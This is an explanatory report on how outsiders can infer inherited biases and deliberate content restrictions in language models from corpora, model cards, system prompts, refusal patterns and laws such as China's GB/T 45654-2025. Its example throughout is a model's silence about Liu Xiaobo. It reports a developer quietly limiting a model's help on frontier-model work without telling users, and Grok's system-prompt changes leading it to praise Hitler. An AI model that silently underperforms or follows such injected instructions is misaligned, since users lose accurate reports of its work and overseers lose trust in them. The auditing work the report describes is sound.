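# Inferring embedded biases and content restrictions in AI models from training data and documentation

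## How biases and restrictions get into a model, and what can be known from outside

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, the collection of text or other material on which its developer trains it. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models, and many people now use them to look things up. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how safety techniques can serve censors, cites a survey of six countries in which the share of respondents using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

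A model's answers may favour one side, leave a subject out or stop at a refusal, and the user usually cannot see why. An inherited bias is a slant that the model picks up from its training data without anyone having chosen it. A content restriction is a limit that someone deliberately set on what the model says, through the data, the training, the instructions or an outside filter. Researchers define "censorship" differently. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, reserve the word for restrictions that a government requires of companies. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, apply it to refusals and omissions whether or not anyone intended them.

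### One question, six places

Liu Xiaobo called for political reform in China and an end to single-party rule. The government imprisoned him, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize. When Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, one Chinese model answered "Who is Liu Xiaobo?" by saying he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. When Noels and colleagues asked DeepSeek about him, it apologized and did not answer. Replies like these could arise at any of six points in building and running a model.

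The trouble may start with the web itself, since a model cannot learn what nobody published, or what a censor deleted before anyone collected it. Decades of digital censorship, Pan and Xu point out, have left some subjects, collective protest among them, largely absent from the Chinese text that models learn from, while government positions turn up in widely used corpora. This reaches models made elsewhere. Noels and colleagues relay an earlier finding that Western models avoid topics forbidden in China when the question comes in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when it comes in Traditional Chinese. Other gaps have duller causes. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a large corpus of English web text, and estimated that 51.3% of its pages sat on servers in the United States. Nigeria, with tens of millions of English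 speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. (Where a server stands is only a rough guide to where the author lives.)

Developers then filter the documents they have collected, using rules or classifiers (programs that sort documents into categories) to remove some before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an ordinary safety filter, built to keep hazardous biology out of a model. A blocklist catches every document with two or more listed terms, and the pipeline either discards the document or passes it to a classifier for review. The same pipeline could remove text about dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo if the blocklist contained their names instead of biology terms. Ball and Hackemann summarise a 2024 *Financial Times* article reporting that Chinese companies filter out politically "problematic" information and compile keyword lists to do so. Filters can also remove more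 than their makers probably intended. Dodge and colleagues found that the list of "bad" words used to filter C4 disproportionately removed text about LGBTQ+ identities and text in African American English.

The text that remains is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The model learns reliably about a person who appears in thousands of documents, but it may learn almost nothing about one who appears in only a handful, and will then often give plausible but false answers. The "Japanese scientist" may have come about this way. Pan and Xu count completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, though the models from outside China also got between 6% and 10% of the questions completely wrong.

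Post-training follows pretraining and uses chosen examples and preferences to shape how the model answers and what it refuses. In the most common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Some developers use a written set of principles in place of the human raters. A model trained on examples that pair a dissident's name with an apology will learn to apologize, even if it learned the dissident's whole biography in pretraining. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator has developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

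After training, the provider also shapes the model's answers with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message each time the model runs. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The passage describes a suspension and export controls that came after the model's training data ends. It also includes instructions to give a fair and accurate account of them and to keep personal opinions out, as with any other current political topic. A provider could likewise use a few lines to give a model information about Liu Xiaobo or to set how it answers questions about him.

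Finally, a separate program may check the question or the answer and block it. Ball and Hackemann recount another case, in which *Financial Times* reporters saw the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it. Developers also use such checks for ordinary safety. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic states that the two share the same weights, so any difference in their answers on such tasks comes from something outside the weights.

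### The same silence from different causes

Suppose a model declines to talk about Liu Xiaobo. Its training text may have treated him as a taboo subject, in which case the refusal is an inherited bias. A developer may have restricted the subject. The model may have no information about him. Or a safety rule written for another purpose, such as preventing damaging claims about real people, may have blocked a harmless question.

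Some refusals do have innocent causes. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) lists harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions beyond a model's knowledge as the usual occasions for refusal. Noels and colleagues collected 156,486 descriptions of political figures, and a second model marked 3.3% of them as refusals. In one of these, Google's Gemini replied that there are two prominent men called Michael Collins. Another came from the French model Mistral, after a prompt that misspelled Clara Petacci's name. But lack of knowledge does not always fully explain a refusal. Models often invent details about people they know little about, so unusual caution around certain people may itself be a restriction.

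The form of a refusal can help locate its source. Noels and colleagues distinguish error messages, canned refusals (identical text in reply to many different questions) and generated refusals, which vary. They take error messages and canned text as signs of a rule outside the model, and varied wording as a product of training. The inference from error messages is fairly safe. When Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent DeepSeek 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, four returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned a blank. The inference from canned text is weaker, because post-training can apparently produce wording as fixed as a filter's. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) records 144 refusals without a stated reason from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 72% of them identical, and a similar stock sentence from Meta's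 Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's apology about Liu Xiaobo could therefore have come from either a filter or training.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the refusal rate, the share of test questions a model declines to answer, cannot by itself distinguish a generally cautious model from one with political restrictions. They therefore kept the request the same and changed only features such as the country it concerned. This reveals a political pattern in the refusals, but they do not claim to know which part of a model's development produced it.

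Some restrictions never show up as refusals. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models. A reader, Jonathon Ready, found the passage in the 319-page document, and Willison (2026) shared it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Without this disclosure, anyone testing the model from outside would probably have attributed the weak answers to limited ability.

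### Four claims

Suppose an investigator finds hostile text about a dissident in a corpus, and the model also produces hostile text about him. To show that the first led to the second, the investigator needs evidence for each of four claims.

Searching the corpus gives the best evidence of whether it contains the material. A developer's description of the corpus is weaker evidence.

Finding a document in a training source does not establish that the model learned from it, because developers draw on different parts of a corpus in different amounts and change those amounts as training goes on. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that general legal collections made up 1.7% of the text mixture in the first two stages of pretraining and none of it in the next stage, when Swiss case law was added at 2.7%. Establishing that a model learned from a document requires the sampling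 record for that version of the model or, where no record is public, signs in the model's output that it was trained on the text.

Showing that particular training material changed a model's behaviour requires comparing two models that are alike in everything except that material. A correlation is easier to get but is weaker evidence. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared political stances in training data with those of the resulting models on eight policy issues and found a high correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. But they also found that the political stances in different models' pretraining corpora are very similar, so a model's stances might well correlate with those in a corpus it wasn't trained on.

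*Someone intended the result.* Showing this requires evidence about people, such as a written policy, an instruction in a system prompt, a set of prompts marked for refusal, or a law together with signs that the company acted on it. The model's behaviour is seldom enough on its own, and Noels and colleagues call intention "often impossible to assess". Pan and Xu think Chinese regulation may be an important factor in the refusals they recorded, but caution that their study does not establish a causal link.

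None of the four follows from the others. For example, a provider can use an external filter to block Liu Xiaobo's name even when the model's training data covers him fully. The block is then clearly intentional, but the training data will show nothing unusual.

### What an investigator can get hold of

An investigator's access determines how many of these claims they can check. An investigator with only documents is limited to what the developer has chosen to publish. This may include a model card or system card, which describes the model and its training, tests and limits, and a behaviour specification, which states how the model should answer and what it should decline. If the training corpus is open, the investigator can search it and count what it contains. Black-box access means only being able to send the model questions and read its answers. Access to the weights means having a copy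 of the model itself. These kinds of access are not cumulative, because a developer can release a model's weights but withhold its corpus.

| Kind of model | Example | Documents | Corpus | Black-box access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes, general on data | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, uneven on data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fully open | Apertus 1.5 | Yes, detailed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

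Most of the best-known commercial models are closed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again covers one model in two forms with different safeguards. Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms. It described the training material of Fable 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets and text from other models. Anthropic (2026) says in a summary for Claude Opus 5 that it collected web data from March 2024 to July 2026 and that the content may include "most forms of publicly available online data". Readers can't tell from these descriptions whether a given page about Liu Xiaobo was in the corpus.

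Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model without the provider's system prompt or outside filter. Liu and colleagues note that every copy keeps the restrictions in the weights but not those in the provider's own software. If the silence about Liu Xiaobo persists on a private machine, it is therefore in the weights, though this test doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training put it there. Downloading the weights does not give the user the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries met an average of 5.19 criteria, and none gave an adequate breakdown of its corpus by subject area. The 14 entries with substantial access to code and data averaged 16.07.

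Apertus 1.5, which Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich and EPFL released in 2026, is a current example of a fully open model. Xu and colleagues publish the weights, the training code, a list of every dataset with version and licence, the post-training examples and preference pairs, and a charter of principles for the model's behaviour. An investigator can in principle examine all four claims. Some material is still missing from the corpus, though no one excluded it for its content. If a website's owner tells crawlers this year not to collect its pages, the project also drops copies of those pages from earlier years. For images and audio, the project largely keeps the filtering that the datasets' original publishers applied, so part of the selection happened before the project began.

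### Where the practice came from

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapted a practice from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators fill in its datasheet by answering questions about who created and funded the dataset, what it contains and what is missing, how they cleaned it, and whether they kept the raw version. Gebru and colleagues did not offer the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

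*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a one- or two-page document to accompany the model itself. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no warning of this in the systems' documentation. Under the proposal, developers would report performance separately for each group. They would report less about training data, since details "may not be possible to provide in practice", and would not have to reveal proprietary methods. The thin data sections of today's system cards are therefore consistent with the original template.

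Researchers began auditing the corpora directly a little later. Dodge and colleagues published some of the first documentation of C4 in 2021, when developers were training large models on it and few people had examined its contents. They found that its largest single source was Google's patent site and that it also included text from US military websites. They also released a downloadable copy, because recreating the corpus with the published scripts cost thousands of dollars.

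Much of the published work now comes from universities. Political scientists study chatbots as a new channel for state information control, and computer scientists run comparisons that would have been hard to do by hand. For instance, in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and rated how favourable each description was. Ball and Hackemann want regulators to make developers open their training data and methods to independent auditors. They also want tests that work without a developer's cooperation, because some developers are beyond the reach of such rules and in some countries the state itself asks for the restriction.

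## Reading what developers publish about a model

Until developers open their training data to auditors, most of what outsiders know about a closed model's training comes from the developers' own documents. Developers write these for researchers, customers and regulators, and any of them may help explain why a model won't discuss Liu Xiaobo. It makes sense to start with the technical report and the model or system card, then read the behaviour specification, system prompt and usage policy, and finally the data summaries that California and the EU now require. The first documents need the closest reading. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent search for company disclosures alongside human experts. The agent found many scattered facts about policies and products that the experts had missed, but it did worse on training data and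 computing. They think this is because such facts are buried in a few long documents.

### Technical reports and model cards

In the technical report, the engineers describe how they built the model. It is usually the best published evidence for the second claim, that the developer trained the model on certain material, because it gives the size of the corpus, its broad categories and the stages of training, though it rarely names sources. Some models have no report. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released none for its flagship Llama 4, and Google's delay in publishing the report and model card for Gemini 2.5 drew attention from British lawmakers.

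System cards mostly cover tests and risks, but they sometimes contain strong evidence of what the developer intended. For example, Anthropic admits that it limits Fable 5's help with developing frontier models, and a company has little reason to invent a restriction that makes its product look worse. A statement that a model has no hidden restrictions deserves less trust, because it doesn't make the product look worse and outsiders can't easily check it. Cards seldom help with the third claim, that particular training changed the model's behaviour. To support it, a developer would have to publish results from before and after that training.

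### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification bears directly on the fourth claim, that someone intended the result. In the 2025 versions of its specification, the Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to take an objective point of view and pursue no agenda of their own, and one heading reads "No topic is off limits". The Model Spec also lists content that the models must never produce, such as sexual material involving minors. Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions by default, to use neutral terms, and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button political issues. So when Claude declines to name the party it prefers, the constitution shows that Anthropic intended this, and there is no need to infer an explanation from the training data.

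Published principles such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution don't show how the developer turned them into training examples or whether the model follows them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones.

A mismatch between a model's published specification and its behaviour can help identify the cause of the behaviour. If an OpenAI model refused to discuss Liu Xiaobo, the Model Spec would suggest an overcautious safety rule rather than a deliberate company policy, although it would not rule out an unpublished exception.

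### System prompts and the Grok episodes

A system prompt is also direct evidence of what the developer intended, and an investigator who can run the model with and without the prompt can see its effect. Three episodes in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, show how much a few lines in a system prompt can change a model's behavior.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed it and said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. In early July, the company added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims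 if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the line.

In September 2025, *The New York Times* reported the results of putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. That month, Musk objected to Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. A day later, its answer was low birth rates. The speed of the change suggests that the prompt was responsible, since changing a model's pretraining takes far longer.

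The episodes also show two ways to misread a prompt. An instruction proves that someone intended a result, but not necessarily that the company did. In both February and May, xAI denied that it had. A published prompt may also be only part of what the model receives. xAI eventually traced the July posts to a code change, upstream of the chatbot and separate from the language model, that had supplied other instructions for 16 hours. Someone reading only the public prompt would probably have blamed only the line about political incorrectness.

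### Developers' own tests of political bias

Some developers also test whether their models meet these aims. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged left-wing to charged right-wing. A model graded the answers on five counts, including whether ChatGPT presented political opinions as its own, covered one side more fully, or refused without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any sign of bias.

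A month later Anthropic published a different kind of test, in which six models answered 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair made the same request from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 97%, followed by Grok 4 with 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 with 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself with 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

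In both cases the developer chose the questions, the scale and the judge, and the model that graded Anthropic's test was also one of those tested. US federal purchasing rules that favour politically neutral models give developers a further reason to report good scores. Anthropic did release its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and its result is easier to believe because two rivals scored higher. A larger problem is that both tests mainly concern American politics, so a model could do very well on them and still refuse every question about Liu Xiaobo. Developers might also train on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its tests. A developer's own test is therefore decent evidence about the behaviour it measures but very weak evidence about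 the cause.

### Usage policies and the summaries the law requires

A usage policy sets rules for users. It can reveal which subjects worry the developer, but the model may still answer requests that the policy forbids. The policy usually contains nothing about training data.

Investigators can now read documents that developers must publish by law. California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. Orr explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including how they acquired and filtered the data. Developers must give the sources and owners of the data, but in no set format, according to the law firm Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Another firm, Davis+Gilbert, notes that the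 text of the law sets no specific penalty. The law may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), so a chatbot built on another company's model could have two disclosures.

The first disclosures contained little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data generated by AI models. It puts the total at "trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words), names no dataset, and describes the processing as "a variety of techniques". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic also gave only broad descriptions.

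The EU's AI Act requires more detail. Providers of general-purpose models must fill in a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The duty began in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027, and enforcement started only on 2 August 2026. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The enforcement deadline seems to have helped, as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

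OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a large developer filled in the template. The company ticked the highest band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Where the template asks for the most relevant websites, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It reports "strong English coverage" but gives no percentages for languages. It says that keyword rules and classifiers help remove content illegal under EU law, and that it filters web pages for "quality and safety", but it defines neither term.

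OpenAI's mention of Common Crawl makes it plausible that a given web page was in the corpus, though OpenAI filtered the archive before training. Its mention of keyword rules shows that it deliberately removes some material, but it doesn't say which words it looks for.

Orr makes the more basic objection that even a full inventory would show what a developer included but very little about why. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers decide which pages to collect first, and research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Summaries written afterwards also present a series of improvised decisions as an orderly process, which hides the points at which someone could have decided otherwise. This matters particularly for the fourth claim, because if a corpus contains little about Chinese dissidents, a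 list of its sources can't show whether a crawler missed the relevant pages or an employee excluded them.

Developers reply that the details are trade secrets. xAI sued California shortly before the law took effect, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels them to speak in violation of the First. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. The trade secret argument has some force against demands for exact data mixtures or filter code, which competitors could copy. It is weaker against Orr's request for reasons, because a developer can explain why it removes a category of text without revealing how its classifier works.

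### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what companies publish about their models. For the December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty concern training data, including its sources, filters, size, languages and subject areas. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, then settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. The companies could contest their scores before publication.

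*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall probably comes from a harder test, since only nine indicators stayed the same, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to publish. Scores were worst on the 34 "upstream" indicators, which cover training data, computing and other resources. Companies met an average of 9.2 of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met three at most, Mistral and Midjourney met none, and IBM met all 34. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many upstream points as the rest, so the chatbots that most people use are among the worst documented.

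The Index measures whether a company discloses something, but doesn't check whether the disclosure is true. The total score also combines training data with topics such as water use and bug bounties. For someone investigating bias, the reports on individual companies are more useful than the ranking because they quote the passage each score is based on.

### DeepSeek's documents side by side

DeepSeek is a good case because it publishes a fair amount and the topics its models avoid are well known. Three documents matter most.

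DeepSeek has published an account of how it trains its models. It says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement before pretraining, and uses algorithms and manual review to reduce the effect of "statistical biases" on "the model's values". In post-training, it says it adds "specialized safety data" to align the model with human values. The account does not mention political content. Chow reported in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company issued the document while Beijing was tightening its oversight of AI.

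The second is the technical report for V4, the model that DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, which builds on the corpus for the earlier V3 and includes web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. The only content filter in its account of the data removes auto-generated and templated web pages. In post-training, DeepSeek trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined their abilities in one model. For tasks without a clear right answer, a model scored the responses against written criteria. The report's table of contents has no section on safety or refusals.

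The third, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, gives the scores behind DeepSeek's place in the Index. It covers the older R1 model, so its scores may not apply to V4. DeepSeek met 5 of the 20 training-data indicators: the sources and purpose of synthetic data, the methods and purpose of filtering, and the size of the corpus. It did not meet the indicators for stating which model behaviours are permitted or prohibited, or for explaining whether its policies differ between regions.

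| Subject | Stated | Can be inferred | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public web data and licensed data | V4's corpus shares much text with V3's | Names of websites, datasets and licensors |
| Languages | A larger multilingual corpus than before | Chinese and English are probably the largest | Share of each language |
| Filters | Hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, infringement, auto-generated pages | People at DeepSeek judge which biases to correct | Word lists, classifiers, amount removed |
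| Post-training | "Specialized safety data" and written scoring criteria | Some refusals probably start here | The examples and the criteria |
| Political subjects | Users must not induce outputs "subverting state power" | The service filters for political content | Subjects that the model itself must decline |

The last row is based on DeepSeek's user agreement, which Stanford CRFM quotes. Users must not enter content that induces the model to oppose the constitution's fundamental principles, damage "the honor and interests of the state" or insult martyrs. Another clause forbids them to work around the service's "filtering mechanisms" with altered characters or similar tricks, and refers back to the list of banned content. A company is unlikely to forbid evading a filter that doesn't exist, so the clause supports the fourth claim, at least for the online service. It also fits the "Content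 Exists Risk" errors that Qiu and colleagues received. The clause doesn't mention Liu Xiaobo or show whether DeepSeek also trained the model to avoid him.

The other inferences are shakier. Correcting "statistical biases" could mean removing ethnic stereotypes or bringing the corpus into line with China's content standard for AI. The sentence also provides little information about any particular model. The data section of DeepSeek's model card for V4 repeats the wording of the public account, which Stanford's researchers had already quoted when they scored R1. All three sources therefore contain the same single statement from the company.

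A point in Stanford's scoring can also mean less than it seems. DeepSeek received one for disclosing its system prompt, which reads "You are a helpful assistant." That text comes from the documentation for programmers, and the prompt in DeepSeek's own app may well differ.

### When silence is evidence

Missing information is evidence of a restriction only if developers with the restriction are more likely to omit that information than developers without it, and often they aren't. The EU template, for instance, covers copyright and illegal content but not political filtering. Almost every developer would therefore leave the subject out of its summary, so the omission doesn't indicate whether a developer filters political content.

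An omission is more informative when other developers have disclosed the same information. IBM's score shows that a company can publish the languages and subject areas of its corpus, so DeepSeek's failure to do so is probably a choice, but that doesn't explain why DeepSeek made it. Copyright lawsuits give developers a strong motive to keep their sources vague, as Orr notes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI lobbied against requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Other reasons are more mundane. One company that Wan and colleagues approached declined to take part because its team was too busy.

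A missing disclosure is more informative where the law requires one, since the developer risks a fine by omitting it. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, tracks the EU summaries and grades them for transparency and usefulness. Of the 80 it has found, DeepSeek-V4's received a D+ for both, while GPT-6 Astra's received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The group also lists 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, need a summary and don't have one, and the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance. Even where a summary is required, its absence mostly reflects how the company handles its paperwork. Three of the missing summaries are for models in IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 series, although IBM has the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index.

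## Laws and standards as evidence of what a model must avoid

Disclosure laws require developers to describe their training data, and other rules govern what a model may produce. Before testing a model, an investigator can read the content rules its developer must follow and use them to predict which subjects the model will avoid, in which languages, and from what date. The model's answers can show that such a prediction is wrong, so it is better evidence than an explanation devised after seeing them.

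The inference works only if the rule covers the company and the company has something to lose by ignoring it. Even then, the inference mainly supports the fourth claim, that someone intended the result.

### What China's standard requires

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) quotes the central provision, which requires services to "uphold the core socialist values" (an official list that includes patriotism and harmony) and not to produce content that may harm national security or that other laws forbid. Training data must come from "lawful sources". *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (Global Voices, 2025) interprets this to mean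 that the data must exclude anything the authorities have censored.

These phrases are too vague to test, but a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives the details. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in April, and it took effect on 1 November. It is aimed mainly at public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, which include any popular chatbot.

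Before collecting data from a source, the provider checks a random sample, and if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" it must not collect from it. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. A source can be a single website, a supplier or a whole open dataset, so the same pages can pass or fail depending on what counts as the source. A news site run by exiled dissidents would probably fail, and the corpus would lose the site's sports reports along with its political coverage. Those pages could pass as a small part of a large open dataset.

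The provider must then filter all of its training data, using keywords, classifiers or manual checks. An appendix lists 31 types of risk, 29 of which apply to training data. The first eight are violations of socialist core values, which include inciting people to subvert state power, separatism and "harming the national image", but also terrorism and pornography. The others are commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, poor answers in sensitive services such as medicine, and nine types of discrimination. In 2009 a court convicted Liu Xiaobo of inciting subversion, so text that supports his ideas could easily fall into that category.

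The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider must update it weekly. It must include at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each type of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides what the other 7,500 cover.

An assessor checks the filtered corpus by sampling at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and reviewing them by hand. At least 96% must be acceptable. The assessor also runs keywords and classifiers over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. These checks measure the overall share of forbidden material fairly well, but they are almost useless for measuring a rare subject. If one document in a million mentions Liu Xiaobo, a sample of 4,000 will include such a document in only about 1 of every 250 checks. A corpus could therefore pass whether it contains all of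 those documents or none.

The last tests concern the model's answers. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and the assessor puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not, and the assessor tries 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

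### Predictions that can fail

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that refused everything about Chinese politics would fail. Yet an answer that harms the national image also counts against the model. The easiest way to pass both tests is to give the official account. A restriction may therefore appear as a fluent, approved answer, and an investigator who counts only refusals will miss it.

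DeepSeek's R1 model may be an example. Global Voices quotes Alex Colville, who researches Chinese media and asked two versions of the model about territorial disputes in the South China Sea. He found that the original version answered in detail, with a slight lean towards the official view, while the May 2025 version gave less information and defended China's position more forcefully. This is only one researcher's impression of the answers on one subject.

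The questions must also cover every language that the service supports, so restrictions added to meet the standard should appear in English as well as Chinese. A slant that a model has picked up only from Chinese text might well be weaker in English. But the standard sets no minimum for each language, so a provider could write nearly all its questions in Chinese. Weaker restrictions in English would therefore fit either explanation.

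The standard also suggests where the restrictions are. The State Administration for Market Regulation defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Under that definition, a company can't reach the 90% mark with an outside filter alone, so some restrictions are probably in the weights. Providers must also check users' questions with keywords or classifiers, so some blocking probably happens outside the model.

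In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, repeating each test five times. They also intercepted the traffic between the browser and the server to see material that the user never saw. The services blocked some questions on arrival, some answers during or after writing, and some web searches. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao were very consistent in which questions they blocked, but the blocking of answers was much less consistent. In some cases the server had already sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer, but the browser didn't display it.

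Dates are less helpful. The standard took effect in November 2025, but it drew on a technical document from February 2024, and a draft was published that May. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud were among the organisations that drafted it, so they knew in advance what it would require. The stricter R1 appeared about a month after the standard was issued and five months before it took effect. There is also little from before the rules to compare, since Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba released their first chatbots to the public in August 2023, after the Interim Measures.

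| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals concentrate on subversion, separatism and China's image | Ask matching questions about China and other countries | Similar refusal rates for every country |
| Questions on China's system and history get the official account | Compare the answers with official and independent accounts | Answers that freely include criticism |
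| Restrictions appear in every supported language | Ask the same questions in Chinese and English | Restrictions in Chinese only |
| Some restrictions are in the weights | Run the downloaded model without the provider's filters | Restrictions disappear |

Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models is relevant to several of these predictions. The standard's effect is harder to infer from answers about Liu Xiaobo himself. Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. "Who is Liu Xiaobo?" is neither on an ordinary reading, so the model should answer it. But his name may well be in the keyword library, and a filter may then block the question. A refusal, a blocked question and a short official biography would all fit the standard, so none of them is strong evidence that the standard was the cause. An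 answer that praised his call to end single-party rule would be much more informative, because it would suggest that the provider had not followed the standard.

### How far the standard binds companies

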